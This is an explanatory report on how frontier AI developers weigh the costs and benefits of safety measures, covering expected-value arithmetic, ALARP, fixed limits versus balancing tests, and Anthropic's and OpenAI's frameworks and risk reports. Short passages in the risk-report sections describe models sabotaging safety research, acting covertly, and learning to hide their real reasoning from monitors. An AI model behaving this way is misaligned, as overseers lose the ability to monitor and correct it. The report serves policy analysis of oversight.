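# How frontier AI developers weigh the costs and benefits of safety measures

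## What a cost-benefit review of a safety measure is

A frontier developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. These models could do serious harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. A safety measure is anything a developer does to make such harm less likely, and it may require giving up money, time or some of a model's usefulness. A cost-benefit review compares what the developer would give up with the harm the measure would prevent, to see whether the measure is worth taking.

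Governments have long run such reviews on roads and regulations, and most of the vocabulary comes from those reviews. AI developers' versions are looser. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rulebook for catastrophic risks, includes the aim that the benefits of its models exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". The policy requires the company to explain whether and why it believes the benefits justify the risks, but not to put a dollar figure on either. The textbook arithmetic therefore works better as a standard for judging developers' decisions than as a description of how they make them.

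This report often uses three technical terms. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, using very large amounts of data, until the model performs well. Inference is running a trained model, for example to answer a user's question. Compute is the processing power that both use, and safety work often competes for it with the company's other work.

### The decisions and the people who take them

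The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has catalogued the more routine measures. Developers filter dangerous material out of the training data. They run classifiers, programs that sort text into acceptable and unacceptable, on users' prompts and the model's answers. They restrict who may use a model, or release it to a small group before the general public. They also pay for extra testing, and for security strong enough to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The most drastic choices are to delay or withhold a model, or to pause a training run.

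Developers made several of the drastic choices in 2026. In August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* described the change as a sign that containing autonomous models increasingly uses up computing resources and slows training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the new precautions to a July incident involving the model-sharing company Hugging Face and to early evidence that a forthcoming model might have critical hacking abilities. By November the company was also holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another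 before it reaches customers. The company concedes that its new requirements slow its releases.

Developers sometimes delay training without an accident prompting them to. Anthropic put off the pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

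Developers usually state who makes these decisions in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they assess severe risks and what they must do about them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published one since a 2024 summit in Seoul. At Anthropic, in-house experts draft a report on the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, learn of the decision afterwards. But both must approve the report if the case for going ahead rests heavily on marginal risk, which is the risk that Anthropic's models add to what other available systems already pose.

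OpenAI divides the work differently. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, the company's Leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The group may advise release, more evaluation or stronger protections, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Zico Kolter chairs the committee, which belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board and covers safety and security across the company.

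Executives at both companies ordinarily make the final decision, and the same executives are responsible for revenue and release dates. Their judgement may still be right, but these other responsibilities make it important to know which costs and benefits they are weighing.

### The basic rule

The standard test for a safety measure fits on one line. Adopt the measure if

(fall in probability of harm × size of harm) + other benefits > forward cost

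A forward cost is one the developer will incur only if it adopts the measure. "Other benefits" covers anything useful the measure does besides preventing the harm it targets, such as catching ordinary fraud.

In an invented example of the rule, a developer is considering a monitor, an automated system that reads what users ask and what the model answers, and blocks dangerous exchanges. The monitor would cost $40 million a year. It would reduce the yearly chance of an incident that does $10 billion of harm from 2% to 1%, and it would have no other benefits.

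The product in the brackets is an expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Without the monitor, the expected loss is 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million a year. The monitor reduces this to $100 million, so its expected benefit is $100 million a year. Subtracting its $40 million cost leaves a net benefit of $60 million.

The $100 million is an average, and the developer would not see that saving in any particular year. Over a century, the monitor would cost $4 billion and prevent, on average, one $10 billion disaster. In nearly all of those years it would make no visible difference, and the finance department could reasonably question the expense. Spending on rare harms generally has this problem, which is a good reason to write down the calculation before the budget meeting.

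The inputs are also guesses, so it helps to know how wrong each can be before the answer changes. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public projects, calls these break-even points switching values. For the monitor, they are a cost of $100 million, a harm of $4 billion, or a fall in probability of 0.4 percentage points, each with the other figures held fixed. A reviewer who is unsure whether the true fall is 1 point or 0.7 doesn't need to settle the question, because the monitor passes either way. If the true fall might be 0.3, the estimate is worth refining, because the monitor would fail at that value.

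The UK government also tells its officials to correct for optimism, since people who propose a project tend to understate its cost and overstate its benefits. Raising the monitor's cost by half and cutting its effect by a third reduces the net benefit from $60 million to just under $7 million. The monitor still passes, but the decision is no longer easy.

### What belongs in the sum

Every figure in the rule is a difference from a baseline, the course of events without the measure. British officials call this baseline "business as usual" and must keep it throughout the appraisal as the benchmark for every other option. In the example, the baseline is the 2% chance that remains with all the developer's existing safeguards running. If a company instead compared its monitor with a model that had no safeguards, it would credit the monitor with risk reduction that its other safeguards already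 provide. A company can also err by leaving out what it was going to do anyway. Suppose a cheaper filter is already due next month and will bring the chance down to 1.3% by itself. If adding the monitor would still bring the chance to 1%, the monitor lowers it by only 0.3 points, worth $30 million, and fails the test at the same price.

A cost-benefit review leaves out sunk costs, which no present choice can recover. If the developer spent $25 million last year on a prototype of the monitor, that spending should not affect the decision to finish or drop it. Transport Scotland's *Reporting of Costs in the Financial Case* (2016) states that the costs that matter in an economic appraisal are those about which someone can still make decisions.

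Using a resource the developer already owns still has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative use of that resource. The UK government tells officials to count this cost even for resources they have already paid for. If the monitor runs on chips that the developer bought two years ago, the purchase price is sunk, but the developer can't use those chips to serve customers or train the next model while the monitor is running on them.

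Most of the cost of a pause or delay is opportunity cost, which involves no cash payment. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reported that OpenAI has acknowledged a competitive cost from its September 2026 pause in training and evaluating its most capable models. A review that counted only cash payments would rate a pause as nearly free and approve far too many, but a review that counted every lost week of sales would never approve one if it ignored the harm avoided.

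Most measures also come in sizes, and here the average can mislead. Average cost is the total cost divided by the total result. Marginal cost is the cost of the next bit of result. The Frontier Model Forum describes how the costs of monitoring behave. A developer can set up a general-purpose language model as a monitor quite easily, but the bill for compute grows with every input it has to check. A classifier trained for the job takes longer to build and costs less to run at scale. Either way, checking everything costs more than checking the most suspicious part of the traffic, and the extra checks will probably catch less. The invented monitor might come in two versions:

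| Version | Cost per year | Chance of harm | Expected benefit | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checks only the riskiest requests | $10 million | 1.2% | $80 million | $70 million |
| Checks all requests | $40 million | 1.0% | $100 million | $60 million |

The developer should buy the small version of the monitor. The full version costs $30 million more and removes only another 0.2 percentage points of risk. That is $150 million per point, and a point is worth $100 million. A review that compared the full monitor only with no monitor would not have shown this, because the full monitor's average cost is $40 million per point. This is one reason British officials normally draw up a shortlist of around five options.

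### Three questions with three answers

So far the calculation has counted the whole $10 billion of harm, regardless of who bears it. A company looking after its own finances would count only its share. Say that lawsuits, fines and lost customers would cost the developer $3 billion, and that the other $7 billion would fall on people who had no say in the decision. Economists call that $7 billion a negative externality, or third-party cost, because it falls on someone other than the party making the decision. For the company, the full monitor now has an expected benefit of $30 million and a cost of $40 million, a loss of $10 million a year. For society, it still brings a gain of $60 million. The monitor is worth its cost to society but not to the company whenever the company's share of the harm is below 40%.

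A measure can also look better for the company than it is for society. The Frontier Model Forum notes that systems tuned to catch more misuse often refuse harmless requests too. If the monitor's false alarms cost users more than $60 million a year in lost work, society no longer gains from it, but the loss might barely show in the company's own accounts.

So it matters whose costs and benefits a developer has undertaken to count. Anthropic has chosen to count those of the whole world, at least for the catastrophic risks that its policy covers. That is broader than the UK government's approach, which normally counts only effects on UK residents. OpenAI's directors are legally bound to consider only the company's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, in decisions on safety and security. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained this concession when they allowed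 the company to restructure, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). On paper, both companies have committed to an assessment much closer to one made for society than to one made for the company alone. But OpenAI's concession applies to directors, and its Preparedness Framework leaves the decision on safeguards to Leadership.

Even a measure that is worth its cost to society may be a poor use of the money. Suppose spending the same $40 million on security instead would cut the chance of the same harm from 2% to 0.5%. The expected benefit would be $150 million and the net benefit $110 million. A developer with $40 million to spend should harden its security first and leave the monitor for later, even though the monitor easily passes the basic rule.

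Security costs about $27 million for each percentage point of risk removed and the monitor costs $40 million, so security ranks higher regardless of the $10 billion figure. This comparison is a cost-effectiveness analysis, which ranks actions by how much of one result each achieves per unit of cost. The UK government recommends it where officials cannot put the main benefits into money, and gives national security as an example of something that is generally hard to price. Many of the harms that frontier developers worry about are also hard to price, so the method suits them well. But a ranking cannot show whether even the best option is worth its cost, which requires putting at least a rough value on the harm.

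A richer developer that can afford both measures still has to judge the monitor by the risk that remains after security is improved. Better security has already lowered the chance of harm to 0.5%. If the monitor again halves the remaining risk, it removes 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25 million a year, but it still costs $40 million.

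## Fixed risk limits and balancing tests in developers' policies

A safety framework has to specify how much risk may remain when a company trains or releases a model. It can set a fixed limit, which forbids going ahead above a stated level of risk whatever the benefit, or use a balancing test, which permits any risk that the benefits justify. British safety law uses a different rule, which requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under this rule, a company must take every safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

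### The rules applied to one model

Suppose the model in the invented example is worth $500 million a year to its users and its developer, and the two versions of the monitor are the only safety measures available. Suppose also that the fixed limit is a 1% chance per year of the $10 billion harm, and that under ALARP a cost is grossly disproportionate when it exceeds twice the expected harm avoided.

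| Option | Cost per year | Remaining chance of harm | Fixed limit | Balancing test | ALARP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No monitor | $0 | 2% | Forbidden | Allowed | Not enough |
| Checks only the riskiest requests | $10 million | 1.2% | Forbidden | Allowed | Not enough |
| Checks all requests | $40 million | 1.0% | Allowed | Allowed | Enough |

The balancing test is the most permissive in this example. The expected harm without a monitor is $200 million a year, well below the $500 million benefit, so the developer may release the model without one. If the model were worth $5 billion a year, the test would allow almost a 50% yearly chance of the disaster.

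A developer can avoid this by comparing the net benefits of the options, which again favours the small monitor. But that comparison is more demanding than asking whether the model's benefits exceed its risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a related point about AI as a whole in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster that can be weighed against its benefits, because developers' choices change the size of the risk.

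The fixed limit rules out the small monitor, which has the highest net benefit, and requires the developer to spend another $30 million to avoid $20 million of expected harm. The limit requires nothing more once the chance of harm is down to 1%, so the developer could turn down a $1 million filter that would reduce the chance to 0.9%, even though that reduction is worth $10 million.

Checking compliance with a limit also requires a good estimate of the total remaining risk. If the estimated risk with the full monitor is between 0.7% and 1.3%, nobody can tell whether the developer has complied. The basic rule avoids this problem because it requires only an estimate of how much the monitor reduces the risk.

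### ALARP and the disproportion factor

The British rule comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when a roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer could refuse a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it took were grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 applied the same idea to employers generally. It puts the burden on them to prove that any precaution they left out wasn't reasonably practicable.

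Safety engineers express "grossly" as a number, the disproportion factor. A company must adopt a measure if

cost ≤ disproportion factor × (fall in probability of harm × size of harm)

A factor of 1 gives an ordinary cost-benefit test, apart from any other benefits. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has not set a formula for choosing the factor. Its guidance cites factors from the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: about 2 for low risks to the public, up to 3 for risks to workers, and 10 for high risks. The HSE disregards whether a particular company can afford the measure.

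In the example, upgrading from the small monitor to the full one costs 1.5 times the harm it avoids. The upgrade therefore fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP requires it. That requirement can change if the developer takes other measures first. Suppose the developer spends $40 million on security, which reduces the chance of harm to 0.5%, and each monitor then removes the same share of the remaining risk as before. The small monitor reduces the chance to 0.3% and the full one to 0.25%. The upgrade still costs $30 million but now avoids only $5 million of expected harm, so it costs 6 times the harm it avoids. The developer could stop at the small monitor if ALARP were applied with a factor of 2 or 3, but not with a factor of 10.

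ALARP also has an upper limit on risk. The HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) suggests that workers should ordinarily face a yearly risk of death of no more than 1 in 1,000, and members of the public who have a risk imposed on them no more than 1 in 10,000. Above those levels, the regulator treats the activity as unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances. Below them, the company must keep reducing the risk until the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

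The HSE rarely needs this arithmetic, because it expects companies to follow recognised good practice first. Frontier developers lack the decades of accident records and engineering standards that a chemical plant can draw on, so they would have to rely much more on guesses about probability.

### Anthropic's move from a limit to a balance

Anthropic has used both a fixed limit and a balancing test. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from May 2025, restated a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". The company used capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, and never gave the acceptable level as a probability. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic science degree make and use a biological or chemical weapon.

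A model at that threshold needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below the threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. If ASL-3 protections were not ready, Anthropic had to find interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If it could not, it would withdraw the model from use, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place.

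None of these steps allowed Anthropic to argue that a model was too useful to hold back. But Anthropic had set the standards themselves by weighing the risks and benefits of frontier development. Among interim safeguards that met the standard, it would choose those that least disrupted customers. It had also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival went ahead without similar protections.

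Version 3.0 replaced this scheme in February 2026. By April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) described regular risk reports in which the company explains its reasoning on whether a model's benefits to the world justify its risks. The most recent version found, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and keeps that test. Anthropic must assess the residual risk (the risk left after its safeguards) for each kind of threat and overall, and weigh it against the benefits. The policy sets no level of risk at which Anthropic must conclude that the benefits are insufficient.

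Anthropic still offers something like the old limit as advice to the industry. For each threshold, it describes what a developer should be able to argue, for example that using the model or stealing its weights will not make outsiders significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following all of this advice unilaterally. It promises to delay only in certain competitive situations, though it would "strongly consider" a pause in others.

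The threshold for automated AI research shows how much changed. In version 2.2, the threshold was AI that could dramatically speed up AI progress, roughly by fitting two years of normal progress into one. A model past it needed, at a minimum, security strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing its weights. The current threshold also involves a doubling of the rate of progress, although Anthropic defines and measures it differently. Reaching it commits the company to ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and externally reviewed risk reports. Anthropic does not generally have to finish this work before it continues training.

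This difference soon mattered in practice. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold. The company based this finding on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published a document saying that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The outside evaluator METR had already found it plausible that models from July had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, while agreeing that their catastrophic risk was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

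### The company's reasons and the critics' answer

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced version 3.0. Its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies didn't settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Anthropic had applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, but felt it had a weak case for asking others to do the same when it was uncertain about the risk itself.

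The other two reasons were that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were prioritising competitiveness and growth, and that a single company might be unable to achieve the safeguards needed for more capable models. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require government help. Anthropic considered defining its higher safety levels so that they would be easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

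These reasons rest on the argument that if careful developers pause while careless competitors continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. But Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means that it gave up its unilateral limit to prepare for a problem it expected to face.

Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, cites the new policy as part of the evidence that Anthropic behaves much like any other AI company. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin objects that this third version abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticism with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including strict biological filters and the delay of a model called Mythos. These examples are relevant to whether Anthropic is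 willing to make sacrifices, but they don't replace a rule that would let outsiders know in advance when it must make one.

A personal defence of the change, *responsible scaling policy v3*, argues that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals did not make similar commitments. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not follow, but worries that other developers will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

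I find the reasons about ambiguity and feasibility fairly persuasive as reasons to rewrite the thresholds.

They are weaker reasons for having no limit at all, since a company that cannot tell whether it has exceeded a limit could also set a lower one.

### The wording at other developers

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* reads more like a limit. Before release, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For a "Critical" model, the framework calls for a halt to development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard, so it also decides what is enough for development to resume.

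In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, because with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI responded by requiring stronger safeguards for release, so the threshold did not work as a permanent ban.

By then OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, a revision it had announced in August after Astra approached the threshold (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Much of the existing text dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 18 November the company published safety measures for research, internal use and public release. They include training without internet access and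 a way to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). It is unclear whether these measures are the promised revision or an addition to the old framework. OpenAI has a separate Frontier Governance Framework from May 2026, but it applied the Preparedness Framework to Astra in September.

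The comparable texts from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI date from 2025, and developers revise such documents often. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, the company must stop development if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot mitigate that risk. Meta also says it weighs benefits as part of its general approach, so its policy combines a limit with some balancing.

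xAI's *Risk Management Framework* has actual numbers. To release a model, the company wants it to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as those about biological weapons, and to give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. These are limits on test results, which may say little about the chance of a disaster. xAI also allows for benefits to outweigh a bad result, for instance if a model with dangerous hacking skills would help defenders more than attackers.

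| Developer | Can benefits offset risk? | Who decides | Main thing left undefined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes, explicitly | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | How large the benefits must be |
| OpenAI | Not in the main safeguard test | Leadership, advised by an internal safety group | When risk is "sufficiently" minimised |
| Google DeepMind | Not in the main safeguard test | A corporate governance body | What level of risk is acceptable |
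| Meta | Partly, below its stopping point | Senior leaders | How to weigh benefits against risk |
| xAI | Yes, in some cases | Staff responsible for particular risks; final authority unclear | How test scores relate to real harm |

These rules are less explicit about costs than about benefits. None of the main tests sets a cost above which a developer may refuse a safeguard. But words like "sufficiently" and "acceptable" are vague enough that cost can influence a decision without anyone recording it.

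### What the EU and California require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to define in advance what makes a severe risk acceptable and to justify those criteria. They must allow a margin for error and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it.

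This has the form of a fixed limit, but each company proposes its own level. The Code also applies a principle of proportionality, which says that assessment and safeguards should be more thorough when the risk is greater. This principle governs how much effort a company makes but, unlike the British test, doesn't require the company to prove that the next safeguard would cost grossly too much. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

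California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less on this point. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards, and review whether those safeguards are adequate before deciding to deploy a model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. This definition determines which risks a developer must address, but it does not set a maximum probability or a ratio of cost to risk reduction.

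A company can comply with a vague framework more easily than with a precise one. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow its own framework, so developers have a reason to promise little. Anthropic's public documents for meeting such legal requirements include a Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its more ambitious Responsible Scaling Policy. This suggests, but does not prove, that the state would look first to the compliance framework. thezvi reports that Calvin objects to this framework as the weaker of the two because it has no binding provisions on models used inside the company.

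### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%.

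Risk tolerance was one of the weakest areas. The companies generally failed to quantify how much risk they would accept or to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. So even the frameworks that appeared to set fixed limits mostly lacked the number needed to do so.

The scores measure documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests. They also depend on the premise that AI developers should meet standards from older industries. They predate Anthropic's change of policy. The finding about missing numbers is more reliable than the overall percentages because a reader can check it without accepting the scoring system.

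### Limits or balancing?

The main argument for a fixed limit is that a company can set it before it knows how much money is at stake. Once a model is ready for release, the executives who must judge its risks also know how a delay would affect revenue. Under a balancing test, they can approve the release by raising their estimate of the benefits, which would have no effect under a fixed limit. In the example, they need to find only $200 million of yearly benefits to justify having no monitor, which wouldn't be difficult for a popular model.

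There is some evidence that fixed limits influence developers' behaviour. Anthropic says its old policy led it to build better classifiers, because the policy made ASL-3 protections a condition of launching certain models. This is the company's own account, and it might have built the classifiers anyway. But it gave this account while explaining why it wanted to abandon the approach, so it had less reason to overstate the policy's benefits.

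One objection to fixed limits is that a company can weaken them by changing their definitions. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in the same month that the company first activated ASL-3 protections, narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders who might steal a model. Anthropic explained that misuse by large numbers of users was more likely to lead to the harm in question than theft by a few employees. That may well be right, but outsiders could not know whether the company would have reached the same conclusion without a launch approaching. Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated research in April and July 2026, saying that the threshold had proven difficult to put into practice, and declared in November that it had been met.

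Supporters of balancing object that a fixed limit leaves out what people lose when a developer holds back a model. A 1% limit applies equally to a model that writes advertisements and one that would speed up the search for new medicines. It also rules out a risk of 1.1% and allows one of 0.9%, though the estimates are nowhere near that precise. A balancing test can account for both the lost benefits and the imprecise estimates, and it at least requires the company to explain what the benefits are.

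A large total benefit does not compensate the people outside the company who may bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. Averages are also a poor guide to irreversible harms, because society can't make up the loss over repeated tries. These are good reasons not to treat the developer's own weighing of costs and benefits as final, though it can still be useful.

British regulators combine a fixed limit with a balancing test by setting a ceiling on risk and requiring further reductions below it. An AI version could forbid any model whose risk exceeded a stated level and, below that level, require each additional safeguard unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The ceiling would prevent developers from using large benefits to justify a risk above it, and the requirement to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) would prevent them from stopping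 once they reached the ceiling. Someone would still have to estimate the risks, which is the hardest part, and an independent regulator would be better placed than the developer to set the ceiling.

Amodei now supports part of this arrangement. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei wants regulators to be able to block training, internal use or release when they consider the risk unacceptable. This fits Anthropic's reason for giving up its own limit, because a legal limit would also bind its competitors.

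## Anthropic's published judgements that benefits exceed risks

Anthropic publicly applied its balancing test in its February and August 2026 risk reports, which its policy requires. OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not let benefits offset risk in their main safeguard tests, so their frameworks do not require such a judgement.

Anthropic gives its February verdict in one sentence of its *Risk Report* (2026). The company believes that its AI development and deployment to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test", because they keep it in a position to carry out potentially beneficial activities. It gives this verdict only after finding low risk in each of the four areas it examined. About four of the report's more than 100 pages concern the benefits. Anthropic expected that part of the argument to matter more "if and when risks rise".

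### Four ratings in words

Anthropic considers four ways its models might contribute to a catastrophe. A model with deep access to an organisation's systems might sabotage them, for instance by altering the results of safety research. AI might automate research and development so quickly that it upsets the balance of power between countries or escapes human control. Individuals or small groups might use a model to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon. Better-resourced teams might use a model to make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

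By August all four ratings were "low", going by the section-by-section commentary of thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

| Risk | February | August |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sabotage (in August, "misalignment in high-stakes settings") | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated R&D | Very low | Low |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low |

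The change in the R&D rating is less certain than it appears in the table. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the rating as staying at "low" with less conviction, but the February summary gives it as "very low". Anthropic may have revised the rating between the two reports.

Anthropic has described the reports as documents that "quantify risk", but the ratings are words, and thezvi doubts that they have strict definitions. A reader can't tell whether a move from "very low" to "low" means the risk has doubled or grown a hundredfold, and can't use the ratings to calculate whether the benefits exceed the risks.

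The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), comes closer to the arithmetic of the basic rule in its chapter on misalignment. Misalignment here means, roughly, that something going on inside a model is unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic trains it on, and could affect what the model does. Anthropic separates the misalignment it already knows about from unknown kinds that would appear across many situations and unknown kinds that would appear only in some. For each it uses the same formula:

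risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic then estimates the terms with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated", which can't be multiplied. The terms also depend on one another. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and it concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. If a model could hide its behaviour, unknown misalignment would be more likely to exist and safeguards would be less likely to catch it.

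### Where Anthropic does give numbers

According to thezvi, Anthropic estimates a 1% to 10% chance that a given threat actor tries to make a new biological weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses or accidentally releases the weapon. Multiplying these gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. Anthropic puts the overall risk at 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which suggests that it assumed about ten actors.

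In a passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic also says that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damages. It thinks a new weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as the pandemic.

These figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose that COVID-19 cost the world $20 trillion, which fits Anthropic's remark, and that the new weapon would cost $200 trillion. The expected harm is then between $1 billion and $400 billion a year. If Anthropic's models raised the chance of an attack by 1% of its current level, they would add between $10 million and $4 billion a year. A few useful products would easily justify the lower figure, but not the higher one.

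A release decision depends on how much the models raise the chance of a successful attempt, but that number is missing. thezvi asks whether the chance shouldn't depend on how much AI helps. He also thinks 0.2% a year, the top of Anthropic's range, is too low even without AI.

In February, Anthropic said that it sometimes roughly estimates expected damages when choosing which threats to prioritise, and at other times reasons informally. It did not include any such estimate in its judgement that benefits exceed risks.

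### The benefits claimed

Anthropic counts only the benefits it adds to those of the AI industry as a whole. This baseline is sensible because most of its customers could buy a similar model from a rival. In February it argued that staying at the frontier lets it put extra effort into especially useful applications, make safety practices cheap enough for others to adopt, and inform the world about AI more credibly.

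Its evidence for useful applications is mostly a record of activity. Anthropic offers nonprofits discounts of 70% to 75%, and more than 10,000 scientists had used its connectors to scientific literature in the previous 28 days. But a discount mainly moves money from Anthropic to a nonprofit, and society gains only if the nonprofit does more as a result. The scientists may have saved a great deal of time, or they may have done much the same work they would have done with a competitor's model. Anthropic doesn't estimate either effect.

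The argument about safety practices is stronger. A company that runs powerful models for millions of people can find out what a safeguard costs and how to make it cheaper, which an outside researcher would struggle to do. Anthropic cites several methods it has published, including an open-source tool called Petri for auditing models and a set of filters against jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards). It says some of its methods for assessing and improving models are now widely used, though it doesn't show how much they have reduced risk at other companies. Anthropic also cites its Responsible Scaling Policy, although that example is weaker now that the company has dropped the policy's unilateral limit.

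The claim about informing the world has some support outside Anthropic. thezvi, who rejects several of the August report's safety arguments, credits the company with voluntarily disclosing alarming information. For example, it disclosed that some of its training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised models' written reasoning. This can teach a model to hide its real reasoning, which Anthropic's monitoring relies on reading.

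### What the test leaves out

Anthropic counts only catastrophic risks, but it includes more ordinary benefits, such as cheaper software for charities. Fraud, lost jobs and ordinary hacking are left out. Anthropic says it deals with less extreme harms through its usage policy and other research. That may be a reasonable way to organise the work, but it makes the test narrower than the word "societal" implies. thezvi finds it odd that the August report still has no separate assessment of hacking, though he understands the argument that hacking may not be catastrophic enough on its own.

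Anthropic also sets aside its effect on the pace of other developers, which may be its largest effect on the world. It acknowledges in the February report that it may be speeding up other developers, including ones with weaker safeguards. Rivals can copy its methods or train their own models on Claude's answers, and its commercial success attracts investment to the whole industry. Faster progress would leave less time for safety research and regulation, but it might also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. Anthropic says that it isn't obvious whether acceleration raises or lowers risk overall, and calls the issue a meaningful caveat to its findings of low risk. It still concludes that benefits exceed risks, which in practice treats acceleration as having no net effect.

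That is harder to accept because Anthropic counts the benefits on its list but not the acceleration, even though every one of those benefits and most of the acceleration depend on its place at the frontier.

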